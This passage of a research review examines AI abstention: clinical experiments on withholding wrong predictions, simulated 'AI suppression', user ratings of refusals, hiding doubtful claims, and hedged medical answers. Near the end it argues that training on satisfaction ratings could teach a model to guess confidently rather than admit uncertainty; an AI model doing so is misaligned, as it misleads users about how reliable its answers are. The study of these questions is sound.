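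The order does not affect the comparison between clinicians who saw the wrong predictions and those who did not, because the researchers assigned clinicians at random and both groups handled their AI cases at the same stage. The finding that withholding reduces unneeded treatments is therefore more secure than the finding that it causes missed ones. Another group of clinicians who worked without AI throughout would have shown whether the order affected the second finding.

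Withholding some predictions also made the cases feel harder to the clinicians. Their average difficulty rating on a four-point scale was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with all predictions shown, and 1.27 with some withheld. Bondi and colleagues suggested that telling people a prediction has been withheld helps because they treat the case as difficult and make more effort. But these clinicians' decisions were no better than without AI, even though they rated the cases as harder.

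#### Experience with AI

Jabbour and colleagues also compared the 78 clinicians who had used a clinical decision support tool before with the 181 who had not.

| Outcome | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy, with experience | 61% | 52% | 61% |
| Treatment accuracy, without experience | 64% | 52% | 55% |
| Missed treatments, with experience | 35% | 38% | 37% |
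| Missed treatments, without experience | 30% | 43% | 43% |

Experienced clinicians returned to their original accuracy when the tool withheld its bad predictions, and missed only slightly more treatments than before. They may have better understood that a tool's failure need not imply anything about the patient. If so, training could prevent much of the harm from refusals.

However, the evidence for this is weak. The study was too small to compare these subgroups reliably, so the researchers did not test the differences for statistical significance. The experienced clinicians were also older, more often male and more often physicians. Most of those who reported how often they used such tools said rarely or sometimes.

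The results by profession also make it hard to draw a simple conclusion about expertise. When the tool withheld its predictions, physicians recovered 2 of the 10 percentage points they had lost to wrong predictions, while physician assistants and nurse practitioners recovered 13 of 18. Missed treatments were about 10 points above the level without AI in both groups. Physicians made up a larger share of the experienced clinicians, so if medical training explained the good results in that subgroup, physicians as a whole should have recovered more.

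### How the researchers chose what to hide

The system in the wildlife study used the model's own score to decide when to defer. Jabbour and colleagues instead used the true diagnoses to choose a set of mostly wrong predictions to withhold. They made about 11% of the set correct predictions, to imitate a selection method that makes mistakes. They chose this design so they could measure how people respond to a refusal without also evaluating a particular confidence score.

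A real cutoff would rarely identify errors this accurately, and some of the cutoffs described earlier withheld many more correct answers than wrong ones. The clinical experiment therefore tested refusals under unusually favourable conditions, and missed treatments still rose.

Its results also allow a rough estimate of how a less accurate selection method would affect treatment accuracy. Withholding predictions that were mostly wrong raised accuracy by 5 points compared with showing them. Showing predictions that were mostly right raised it by 5 points compared with no AI, so hiding those would probably lower it by at least as much. If half of the withheld predictions were right, the gains and losses would roughly cancel. If refusals themselves also lower accuracy, as the 7-point gap suggests they might, withholding those predictions would do worse than showing everything.

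This estimate assumes that the two sets of conditions are otherwise similar, which they probably are not. Clinicians working without AI made the right treatment decision for 76% of the conditions that the tool predicted well and only 62% of those it predicted badly. Like the wildlife model, the tool tended to fail on cases that people also found difficult. A cutoff based on uncertainty might also hide mid-scale scores, which may influence clinicians less than confident mistakes do.

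The experiment was an online survey without real patients. Clinicians in a hospital would feel more pressure to get the diagnosis right, and could order another test or ask a colleague. Any of these could reduce the harm from a refusal, but a busy clinician might also give the hidden condition less thought.

### Simulated suppression of AI predictions

Some medical researchers call the same approach "AI suppression". They have mostly estimated its benefits by combining decisions clinicians made with AI and decisions they made without it.

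Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians to look for ruptured anterior cruciate ligaments in MRI scans of 200 knees. Each clinician read all the scans twice, 14 days apart, once with an AI diagnosis and once without. A random draw decided which came first.

The AI improved clinicians' accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. Across 8,000 decisions, clinicians who had been wrong alone gave the right diagnosis with correct AI advice 833 times, while those who had been right alone gave a wrong diagnosis with incorrect advice 132 times. Wang, Ding and colleagues attribute these 132 errors, nearly half of the 290 that clinicians made with the AI, to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. None of the 20 clinicians they interviewed afterwards believed the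 AI had misled them.

The AI may have misled clinicians in fewer than 132 cases, because people can change their minds between two readings for other reasons. In roughly 60 cases, clinicians went from a wrong diagnosis to a right one even though the AI's diagnosis was wrong. The AI's diagnosis can't explain those changes, and similar inconsistency probably accounts for some of the 132 errors.

All of these results come from real decisions except the benefit of suppression, which was simulated. Wang, Ding and colleagues fitted a statistical model to estimate when AI advice was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. By the model's estimate, this was the case when the AI put the probability of a rupture between about 0.10 and 0.88, a range that included 16 of the 200 scans. For those scans, they replaced each clinician's decision with the one that clinician had made without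 AI.

The simulated change reduced misled decisions from 132 to 77, but also reduced corrected ones from 833 to 806. Total errors fell 8.6%, from 290 to 265. The paper's larger figure, a 41.7% reduction in automation bias, counts only misled decisions and leaves out the mistakes that the hidden advice would have corrected.

The estimate is probably somewhat optimistic even if clinicians respond to refusals as assumed. The researchers used the same decisions to choose the range and measure its benefit, so it partly fits chance patterns in those data. A fair test would apply the range to new scans and new clinicians.

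The best range also depended on the reader. It was 0.03 to 0.79 for sports medicine experts and 0.13 to 0.89 for clinicians outside the specialty. Using separate ranges reduced simulated errors by 12.1% for the experts and 5.2% for the non-specialists. Experts read 96.5% of scans correctly without AI, compared with 79% for non-specialists, so withholding the system's advice was less likely to cause them errors.

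#### Auditor models

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, also simulated the clinicians' responses to the AI. They used records of hundreds of thousands of emergency department visits at two American hospitals. One task was to predict at triage, when staff decide how urgently a patient needs care, whether the patient would die during the visit or need intensive care within 24 hours. The other was to predict at discharge whether the patient would return within 30 days.

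A second model, called an auditor, decided which of the main model's predictions to hide. The researchers tried three auditors, two that predicted whether the main model was wrong and one that predicted whether its uncertainty was high. One of the error-predicting auditors also used the clinician's decision, so in practice it could work only after the clinician had recorded a first judgment.

The clinicians' original decisions came from the records, but no clinician saw the AI's predictions, so Brown and colleagues used two rules to simulate how clinicians would have responded. The simulated clinicians always accepted a warning about a patient who was elderly, took at least five medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe main complaint, and accepted warnings about other patients 20% of the time. They never accepted a prediction that a patient was less ill than they had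 thought. If the auditor hid a prediction, the clinician's recorded decision stood.

The table shows the AUROC of the resulting decisions with a realistic main model. AUROC here measures how well the decisions separate patients who had the bad outcome from those who did not. The last column gives the best of the three auditors for each task.

| Task and hospital | AI alone | Clinicians alone | All predictions shown | Some predictions hidden |
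|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.784 |
| Triage, Beth Israel | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.914 |
| Discharge, Beth Israel | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.917 |

At triage, where the model did better than the clinicians, hiding some predictions lost some of the benefit of showing them all. At discharge, where the clinicians did better than the model, hiding some predictions removed most or all of the harm of showing them all, but clinicians without AI did about as well. Hiding some predictions therefore beat every alternative only for discharges at Vanderbilt, and by a small margin.

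Brown and colleagues also tested an artificial model that gave the correct prediction 95% of the time. With that model, showing every prediction was better than using any auditor on all four tasks. An auditor that worked well with a mediocre system could therefore do harm after the system was upgraded if nobody adjusted the auditor.

Suppression could also treat patients unequally. If the main model works badly for one group of patients, an auditor may hide most of its predictions for that group, so that the benefits of AI go to everyone else. Brown and colleagues compared patients by race, age and gender using a measure called absolute average odds difference:

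unfairness = ½ × |difference in detection rates| + ½ × |difference in false alarm rates|

The detection rate is the share of patients with the bad outcome whom the decisions correctly identify. If two groups had detection rates of 80% and 70% and false alarm rates of 10% and 14%, the unfairness would be half of the first gap plus half of the second, or 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. A value of 0 means that both rates are the same for the two groups.

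With the realistic model, suppressing some predictions was fairer in most cases than showing them all. When the AI outperformed clinicians, some form of suppression improved on the clinicians' decisions without making them less fair. When clinicians outperformed the AI, they were at least as fair without it. Of the three auditors, the one that looked for high uncertainty gave the fairest results in four of the eight experiments. These results are encouraging, but Brown and colleagues did not test a main model with a strong bias against one group, where hiding predictions could do the most harm.

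The records also measure clinicians' judgment imperfectly. If staff correctly identified a patient as urgent and the patient recovered because of rapid treatment, the analysis would count that decision as a false alarm.

The simulation's rule that clinicians never accept a reassuring prediction is a more serious problem. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, missed treatments rose from 31% to 41% when clinicians saw wrong predictions, probably because some of those predictions wrongly ruled out a condition and clinicians believed them. Wrong reassurance can't cause harm in the simulation, so the simulation can't show any benefit from hiding it. It also can't produce the extra missed treatments that followed refusals.

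### The assumption behind the simulations

Both simulations assume that when people learn that a system has withheld a prediction, they decide as they would have without AI. The cost formulas described earlier make the same assumption. The experiments with real refusals suggest that this assumption can be wrong, and the estimated benefits are small enough for the error to matter.

In the knee study, hiding the AI's advice on 16 scans affected 640 decisions by the 40 clinicians and prevented 25 errors. If the refusal message caused errors in another 4% of those decisions, the benefit would disappear. The table applies the differences that Jabbour and colleagues measured between refusals and no AI. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the table shows only how sensitive the estimate is to the message's effect.

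| Assumed effect of the refusal on accuracy | Added errors in 640 decisions | Net change in errors |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in the simulation | 0 | 25 fewer |
| 1 point lower, as for diagnoses | About 6 | About 19 fewer |
| 7 points lower, as for treatments | About 45 | About 20 more |

Reading a scan is a diagnostic task, so the 1-point difference is the more relevant of the two, and most of the benefit would remain. The notice in the wildlife experiment raised accuracy by 3.5 points, which would nearly double the benefit if it applied here. But that experiment compared photographs with and without the notice, in a survey where participants knew about the AI, so it doesn't show how a refusal compares with having no AI.

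A simulation can predict accuracy correctly and still miss a change in the kinds of error. After a refusal, the share of missed diagnoses was 7 points higher than without AI and the share of false diagnoses was 7 points lower, although diagnostic accuracy was only 1 point lower. For a disease that is dangerous to miss and easy to treat, the increase in missed diagnoses would do more harm than the drop in false diagnoses would prevent.

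Refusals may also change how people treat the predictions they still see. Brown and colleagues suggest that users might start to ignore a system that shows its predictions only some of the time. Users might instead learn that visible predictions are usually right and stop checking them. Some errors always pass a cutoff, and less checking could make them more harmful, especially if the main model becomes less accurate over time and the auditor does not detect the decline.

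The clinical experiment offers little evidence of either problem. For the visible predictions, which were mostly correct, treatment accuracy was 83% when the tool withheld other predictions and 81% when it withheld none, so clinicians did not seem to ignore the tool. But six cases are too few to show what would happen after months of use, and the published averages combine the few wrong visible predictions with the correct ones.

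*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) reports that there is little research on how users respond to abstention. It distinguishes between what users learn from an explanation of the system's policy and what they learn by experiencing that policy. Most of the evidence from Jabbour and colleagues concerns the explanation, since clinicians read about deferral just before using the tool and had little time to learn from experience.

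A system could also hide only part of its output, or delay it, so that people aren't left with a gap to interpret. *Should I stay or should I show?* describes a 2023 method by Ma and colleagues that estimates whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right about a case. When the person is, one version hides the recommendation but still shows the AI's explanation, while another shows the recommendation only after the person has made their own judgment. Delaying the recommendation could keep it from shaping a clinician's first impression while still offering a second opinion. But the clinician might still change a correct decision after seeing it, and the extra step would take time.

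Brown and colleagues propose a clinical trial that compares showing AI recommendations for every patient, withholding some of them, and using no AI. Running all three conditions at the same time would remove the uncertainty about case order in the clinical experiment. The trial would also need to count missed and unneeded treatments separately, and to use a real auditor, so that it measured both the harm of hiding correct predictions and the benefit of hiding wrong ones.

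## Experiments on how people judge refusals and hidden content

A refusal can lead to better decisions and still annoy the person who gets it. Operators can lose annoyed users to a chatbot that answers everything. Companies also train their models on people's ratings of replies, so a kind of reply that people dislike may become rarer even if it is useful.

Two experiments appear to have conflicting results. In one, people were much less satisfied with refusals than with false answers. In the other, people trusted a system more when it removed its doubtful claims than when it showed them.

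### False answers and refusals

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 599 American adults each read 18 questions with an AI's reply to each. Nearly three quarters of the participants used AI tools at least a few times a week. The questions, such as whether American lawyers can lie on a client's behalf, came from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written a correct answer and a deliberately false one to each question in advance. Some replies were refusals, which said only that the system was unable to answer.

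Participants in one group got 9 correct answers, 9 false ones and no refusals. Two groups got 2 refusals per person and another two got 4, with the other replies again split equally between correct and false answers. In one group of each pair, refusals came with a reason, either that the system "couldn't find sufficient relevant information" or that it had found conflicting information.

The table shows how satisfied participants were with each kind of reply, on a scale from 1 to 5.

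| Refusals among the 18 replies | Correct answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Two, unexplained | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Two, explained | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Four, unexplained | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Four, explained | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

Participants also rated the accuracy of every answer from 1 to 5. Correct answers averaged about 3.9 and false ones about 3.1. People preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers less accurate than correct ones. Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction depends on more than perceived accuracy, and that people value getting a definite answer.

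However, participants rated the accuracy of the false answers at 3.1, slightly above the middle of the scale, so on the whole they did not recognise them as false. They preferred an answer that seemed fairly plausible to no answer at all, which is much less surprising than preferring an answer they knew was wrong. Satisfaction and perceived accuracy were both roughly 0.8 points lower for false answers than for correct ones. The experiment did not test whether people would still prefer a false answer once they knew it was false, because the researchers revealed the deception only after collecting all the ratings.

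Some features of the study probably made refusals look worse than they would in a system with a good cutoff. Nahar and colleagues left out obscure topics and trivia, where a language model is likely to be unsure. An AI that can't name the station that first showed *To Serve and Protect* might seem reasonable, but one that can't answer an ordinary question about lawyers seems incompetent. Participants had not chosen the questions and had no use for the answers, so a false answer did them no harm. They also had to rate their satisfaction "with the AI's answer" even when there wasn't one, which may partly explain low ratings.

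### Ratings of the whole system

After the last reply, participants rated the system itself on 13 items, including its competence, trustworthiness, usefulness and likability, and whether they intended to use it in the future. The average of these items did not differ significantly between the five groups. The system that never refused scored 0.09 points higher than the average of the others (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.28). Refusals could still have had a small effect on opinions of the system, but a large one is unlikely.

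The refusals did lower people's average satisfaction across the session's 18 replies. It was 3.38 with no refusals and 3.21 with two explained ones, which was only just a statistically significant difference. The averages in the table imply about 2.91 for four unexplained refusals. People apparently disliked the refusals when they happened but gave them little weight when they judged the system afterwards.

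Earlier research on classifiers had similar results. Nahar and colleagues cite *Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) for the finding that people judged systems that withheld uncertain predictions to be as competent and trustworthy as systems that always gave one. Papenmeier and colleagues also found that suggestions on ambiguous cases can influence people without their noticing, even towards wrong decisions. They argue that withholding such suggestions is worthwhile if it doesn't damage the system's credibility.

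Both results should reassure operators somewhat, but each participant in the 2026 experiment saw only one version of the system and spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey. Someone who uses two chatbots every day can compare them and might come to prefer the one that refuses less.

Nahar and colleagues also tested whether refusals make a system's other answers more believable. Participants rated the answers of systems that refused some questions as no more accurate, and no more confident, than those of the system that never refused, so they did not seem to take refusals as a sign that the other answers were given with high confidence.

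This judgment was right in the experiment because half of the answers were false in every group (9 of 18, 8 of 16 or 7 of 14), so refusals had replaced correct and false answers equally. A confidence score no better than chance would produce the same pattern. The result therefore can't show whether people would give credit to a system whose refusals lower the share of false answers.

Users might not notice when refusals make the remaining answers more accurate. Suppose all four refusals had replaced false answers, leaving 9 correct answers and 5 false ones. The error rate among the answers shown would fall from 50% to 36%. If people rated each kind of answer as they did when there were no refusals, average perceived accuracy would rise only from 3.52 to 3.65. Users who can't tell which answers are false have little chance of learning from experience that the refusals are selective. Nahar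 and colleagues suggest that telling users about a system's confidence threshold may help. If the operator has measured the error rate of the answers shown, that rate would probably be more informative than the threshold.

### People who dislike uncertainty

People also differed in how they rated the system, which the average rating does not show. Psychologists call the desire for definite answers and the dislike of ambiguity "need for cognitive closure." Nahar and colleagues measured it before the experiment with six statements, such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain."

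Among people one standard deviation above the average on this measure, the estimated rating was 3.64 for the system that never refused and 3.23 for the systems that refused. Among people one standard deviation below the average, the estimates were 3.06 and 3.30 respectively, but this difference was not statistically significant. Refusals may have had little effect on the overall average rating partly because some people disliked them while others slightly preferred them.

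People with a high need for closure were no more dissatisfied with the refusals themselves, which is harder to explain. Their satisfaction was 1.93 points lower for refusals than for answers, compared with 1.96 points lower for people with a low need for closure. But ratings of single refusals were already close to the minimum, which left little room for anyone to rate them lower than average.

People with a high need for closure were also worse at telling true from false answers. They rated correct answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people with a low need. The difference is modest, but the people who most favoured a system that always answers were somewhat less able to spot its mistakes. Users who set their own cutoff could adapt it to their circumstances, but some of those who need protection most might choose the lowest setting.

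Nahar and colleagues advise against lowering the standard for answering to please these users. They suggest giving fuller explanations or clearer next steps instead.

### Explanations

Adding a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when there were two refusals, but the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 when there were four was not statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues conclude that an explanation can make an occasional refusal more acceptable but can't make up for repeated failures to answer.

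Repetition could also have weakened the effect, since a stock phrase may sound less sincere the second time. Participants who got two explained refusals saw each of the two reasons once, while those who got four saw each reason twice.

Neither growing annoyance nor repetition easily explains the whole difference. At their first two refusals, participants in the four-refusal group had seen no more refusals than people in the two-refusal group. If they also rated those two 1.91 on average, their ratings of the last two would have had to average 0.91 to produce the overall average of 1.41, but the lowest possible rating was 1. Some of the difference may come from chance or from refusals that came close together. The true effect of frequency is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

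Participants who had received explanations also held less negative views of AI refusals in general, by 0.33 points on average, and this difference did not clearly depend on frequency. Questions at the end of the experiment measured these views, asking, for example, whether participants found refusals frustrating or saw them as a sign of failure. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and explanations did not improve ratings of the system.

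The experimenters assigned the reasons regardless of what the models had found. Participants were still more satisfied when they got a reason, and equally so whether it was conflicting or missing information. An operator could therefore raise satisfaction by inventing an explanation. A true explanation might also help users decide what to do next, such as comparing sources when the information conflicts or looking elsewhere when it is missing.

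### Redirection and partial answers

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) compared four styles of refusal in two studies: refusing briefly with no reason, giving a factual reason, expressing an opinion about the request, and diverting the user to something the system could help with. Participants found the brief refusals more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style.

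The study of technical limitations is a closer comparison for a confidence cutoff than the study of policy restrictions. The comparison is still imperfect, because a model that can't do a task has no correct answer to withhold.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied only policy refusals. They collected 3,840 ratings from 480 Americans, who read replies to requests that could involve offensive language, dangerous topics, false information or privacy. Participants had to imagine either a harmless or a malicious motive for each request. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a coffee-table book or looking for material to offend people.

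The replies were a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of related information, and what Zheng and colleagues call partial compliance. A partially compliant reply gives general information on the topic, leaves out usable details and never says that it is refusing. All four alternatives scored below a full answer, and flat refusals scored worst. Compared with a full answer, partial compliance lowered scores less than half as much as flat refusal did on each positive measure, including helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again.

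When a system is unsure of an answer, the closest equivalent to partial compliance is a vaguer answer. Participants' liking for partial compliance suggests that users may accept vagueness more readily than refusal. However, a policy refusal leaves out details because they could be dangerous, and the user may have no legitimate need to know that they exist. Users do need to know when the system is unsure, because that is their reason to check the answer, and a vague reply that appears complete hides the uncertainty.

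A vague answer is also possible only when there is something less specific to say. The television question already states that the station was American, so answering "an American station" would only repeat the question.

Directing users to another source suits such questions better. In *Learning from AVA* (2026), a study of an AI assistant for policy and development research, users gave their reactions to its "I don't know" replies. One user found even those replies very useful. Another did not want "the choice being no answer" and warned that repeated refusals would send them to Google. A third compared the assistant with an honest person, who would admit not knowing and then say where to find the information.

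Pointing the user to a good source could reduce harm as well as annoyance by making the user's next step easier and more reliable. But these studies asked people to rate refusals, and ratings can't show whether anyone would use the source or find a correct answer there.

### Removing doubtful claims from a longer answer

In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) tested what happens when a system hides only part of an answer. The participants were 148 IBM employees in 22 countries, and both researchers also work at IBM. Each participant imagined being a journalist and read four short biographies written by ChatGPT. The biographies came from a 2023 dataset in which people had already checked every claim. They contained 34 claims on average, and 43% of the claims were wrong.

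Each participant saw the biographies in one of five forms:

- the original text, unmarked
- the original text with wrong claims highlighted in orange
- the original text with correct claims highlighted in blue
- a text with "[..]" in place of wrong claims
- a text with wrong claims made vague enough to be true

In the vague version, for instance, a move to Paris in 1950 became a move to another country in the 1950s. A language model rewrote the claims, and the researchers corrected the output by hand. They chose the "[..]" mark after interviewing six people, most of whom wanted to know that something was missing but disliked a longer notice.

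After each biography, participants judged whether a statement about the person was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page before deciding. At the end they rated their trust in the system's ability, goodwill and integrity.

| Form of the biography | Trust in the system (1–5) | Perceived correctness (1–5) | Statements judged correctly | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 3.22 | 3.15 | 78% | 58% |
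| Wrong claims highlighted | 3.23 | 2.78 | 66% | 37% |
| Correct claims highlighted | 3.31 | 3.17 | 78% | 60% |
| Wrong claims removed | 3.87 | 3.77 | 86% | 59% |
| Wrong claims made vague | 3.87 | 3.78 | 90% | 56% |

Trust and perceived correctness were significantly higher when the system removed wrong claims or made them vague than with any version that kept them. The evidence on participants' own judgments is weaker, because both ways of hiding errors did better than highlighting them, but neither was significantly better than leaving the text unmarked. Participants also wanted to use the system more when it hid errors (2.83 and 2.90, compared with 2.26 for the unmarked text), but the differences between the groups were not significant.

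Do and Geyer call correct judgments "appropriate compliance" and argue that hiding errors calibrates trust. The term fits texts that still contain the errors, because a participant has to resist a false claim to judge it correctly. Once the system has removed the claim, a participant can reject it without resisting the system. The higher scores are better evidence that the edited texts misled fewer people than that those people got better at judging when to trust an AI.

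The poor result for highlighted errors is surprising because the highlights were always right. Fewer people in that group opened Wikipedia, which might explain some of their mistakes, although the difference was not statistically significant. Highlighting did not raise trust above the level for unmarked text in this experiment, but *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2024) found that showing scores for factual accuracy did.

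#### Perfect removal

Human labels determined what to hide, so the edited biographies omitted every known error and kept every correct claim. A real confidence score would miss some errors and hide some correct claims. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, even a score with an AUROC of 0.85 discarded 28% of the correct answers. At that rate, an average biography here would lose about 5 of its roughly 19 correct claims.

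Participants in this experiment would have had trouble noticing such losses because they knew almost nothing about the people in the biographies, with an average familiarity of 1.05 out of 5. A reader who knew that a biography had left out its subject's most famous work might trust the system less.

Do and Geyer found no significant difference between forms in ratings of completeness, coherence, relevance and conciseness. They conclude that hiding errors maintained the perceived quality of the answers, but the study was too small to establish this. Completeness averaged 3.45 for the unmarked text and 3.07 for the text with removals, and with about 30 people in each group, a real loss of that size could easily fail to reach significance. The vague version scored 3.43 for completeness, so rewriting may avoid a loss that deletion causes. However, the vague version was corrected by hand, and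 an automatic system's output would not be. When Goren and colleagues automated a similar method, an AI judge usually preferred the original text for the strongest model they compared.

Hiding claims also helped more because the error rate was high. Removing 43% of the claims made these biographies much more accurate, but newer models make fewer mistakes on many subjects, so a filter has fewer errors to remove and wrongful removals account for more of its effect.

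### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how much participants had left to read. Refusals in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues gave people no answer, while Do and Geyer's participants still got a biography with more than half of its claims intact, which was often enough for the task. Do and Geyer's participants also rated the biography as a whole. If they had rated each "[..]" separately, they might have been as dissatisfied as the people who got refusals.

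The main results also measure different things. The low scores for refusals are for satisfaction with single replies, while the high scores for hidden errors are for trust in the system. When Nahar and colleagues asked about the system as a whole, including its trustworthiness, refusals made no significant difference. The remaining disagreement is therefore over whether withholding content improves people's opinions of the system or has no effect on them.

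The accuracy of the remaining content probably explains most of that. Hiding claims cut the error rate in the biographies from 43% to zero, and participants noticed that the text was more accurate. Refusals in the other experiment left the error rate at 50%, and participants correctly saw no improvement. If so, people trust a system more when they can tell that the content it shows them is better, not because it withholds things.

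Readers may have needed the link to Wikipedia to tell the difference. More than half of the people who read the unmarked biographies opened it, and many of them would have found mistakes. Users who never check may trust an unfiltered answer as much as a filtered one, because they see no errors in either.

An experiment could test this explanation by independently varying whether the system hides whole answers or single claims and whether its confidence score is good or poor. If trust depends mainly on accuracy, it should rise with a good score in both cases and not change with a poor one. If people mainly object to getting no answer, hiding whole answers should lower trust even when it prevents many errors. The experiment would have to include cases where the system wrongly hides content, which Do and Geyer excluded, and let some participants check the answers.

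### Training on user ratings

Many developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which bases rewards on how people rate or compare replies. Nahar and colleagues warn that this could teach a model to guess. In their example, the question is about the capital of Pennsylvania in 1850, and a rater may suspect that "State College" is wrong but still prefer it to a reply that the model isn't confident enough to answer.

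Chow's formula gives a rough idea of how strong the pressure would be, if the average satisfaction ratings stand in for the values of a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. Using the best-liked refusals, the rare ones with explanations, gives

cutoff = (1.91 − 2.99) / (3.77 − 2.99) = −1.4

Withholding even a false answer lowers satisfaction by at least one point, so a model trained only to maximise these ratings should never refuse, even if its answer is almost certainly wrong. Better confidence scores would not change this, because a system that withheld only false answers would still get lower ratings than one that showed every answer.

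Having raters check the facts would help, but perhaps not enough. If they gave every false answer the lowest possible rating, 1, and the other ratings stayed the same, the cutoff would be (1.91 − 1) / (3.77 − 1), or about 0.33. The model should then answer whenever it had more than about a one-in-three chance of being right. If refusals were unexplained, the cutoff would be about one in twelve.

The rating scale causes part of this problem. The lowest score is 1 for both a wrong television station and a wrong drug dose, so the ratings can't reflect that the second mistake is a hundred times worse. But raters who knew that a refusal had replaced a false answer might rate the refusal more generously, which would raise the cutoff. These calculations also treat every step on the scale as equally valuable, and few people use rating scales that precisely.

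Training does not have to follow users' preferences this closely. Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models, which score replies during training, and GPT-4o as a judge. Several ranked flat refusals highest when the request came with a malicious motive, although users rated such refusals worst. Partial compliance, the kind of refusal users liked best, often ranked last. The models also differed in when they ranked a full answer highest.

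Developers may have good reason to overrule users' preferences about policy refusals, since satisfying a user with a malicious motive isn't a good outcome. A reason to overrule them about doubtful answers is that users often can't tell which answers are wrong. Developers can instead reward correctness directly on questions with known answers, as several of the training methods described earlier do, and use human ratings for what people can judge, such as whether a refusal is polite and gives a useful next step.

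Operators face a similar problem when they use ratings to adjust a cutoff. Operators who relied on satisfaction with single replies would tend to remove the cutoff, while overall ratings of the system might hardly change with it. Neither measure would reveal harm that users are unaware of, such as the treatments that clinicians missed after a tool deferred to them. Nahar and colleagues recommend separately measuring whether answers are correct, whether refusals are appropriate and what users think.

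## Experiments on showing the answer with a warning or confidence level

If an AI flags a doubtful answer instead of withholding it, the user still gets the answer when it is correct. But under the cost formulas described earlier, flagging can be better than refusing only if it reduces users' acceptance of wrong answers by a larger fraction than their acceptance of right ones.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in earlier experiments with highlights and verbal hedges, some kinds of uncertainty information helped people rely on AI appropriately and others didn't. A flag can help if it appears mostly on wrong answers, because people then only have to heed it. It can also help by prompting people to check the answer, if they have a way to do so.

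### Hedges on medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges that could help only by prompting people to check the answers. They asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, which were adapted from real Microsoft Copilot answers from July 2023. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong.

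One group saw the answers without hedges. In two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than a plain one. A fourth group had no AI.

| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Answered correctly |
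|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | – | 74.2% |
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% |
| Some first-person hedges | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% |
| Some impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges significantly reduced participants' agreement with the AI and their confidence, and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, but none were statistically significant. People without AI gave the same answers as the AI 58.4% of the time.

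In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues looked at the AI's right and wrong answers separately. The table restates their results as the share of the AI's answers that people gave as their own.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (same answer reached independently) | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| Plain answer, group with no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
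| Plain answer, first-person group | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| Hedged answer, first-person group | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Plain answer, impersonal group | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Hedged answer, impersonal group | 83.1% | 52.0% |

In the first-person group, a hedge cut acceptance of wrong answers by 15% and of right answers by 3%. In the impersonal group, the cuts were 23% and 12%. Both hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than right ones, which is necessary for flagging to be worthwhile. It isn't sufficient, though, because people without AI also did well on these questions.

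Suppose that all errors count equally and that people who get a refusal do as well as the group without AI. If p is the share of the AI's answers that are right, the share of questions people answer correctly with a first-person hedge is 0.892 × p + 0.520 × (1 − p). By the same calculation for the other options, the first-person hedge is best when p is between about 53% and 74%. Refusing is best below that range, answering plainly is best above it, and the impersonal hedge is never best.

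Even in the range where the first-person hedge is the best option, it beats the next best by at most 1.6 percentage points, far less than an experiment of this size could detect. Choosing between a hedge and a refusal would therefore have made little difference here, at least to accuracy.

The refusal does well in this comparison because people had a good alternative, which was to search the internet themselves. In the group without AI, 93% of answers drew on the person's own search, compared with 19% in the group that saw plain answers. The hedged answer would look better for someone without the time or means to search.

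Hedges also worked partly by sending people to other sources. People in the first-person group reported doing their own search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones. They also accepted 56% of wrong plain answers, compared with 67% in the group that never saw a hedge. The researchers did not test this difference, but seeing hedges on some answers may have made people more careful with the others.

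First-person hedges were more effective, but they also made people less willing to use the system. Willingness fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale with first-person hedges, but did not fall with impersonal ones. The way people explained the hedges may be part of the reason. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 21% blamed the limits of the AI, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. People may not check a system's answers unless the hedge makes the system look fallible.

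### Confidence labels that match the answer

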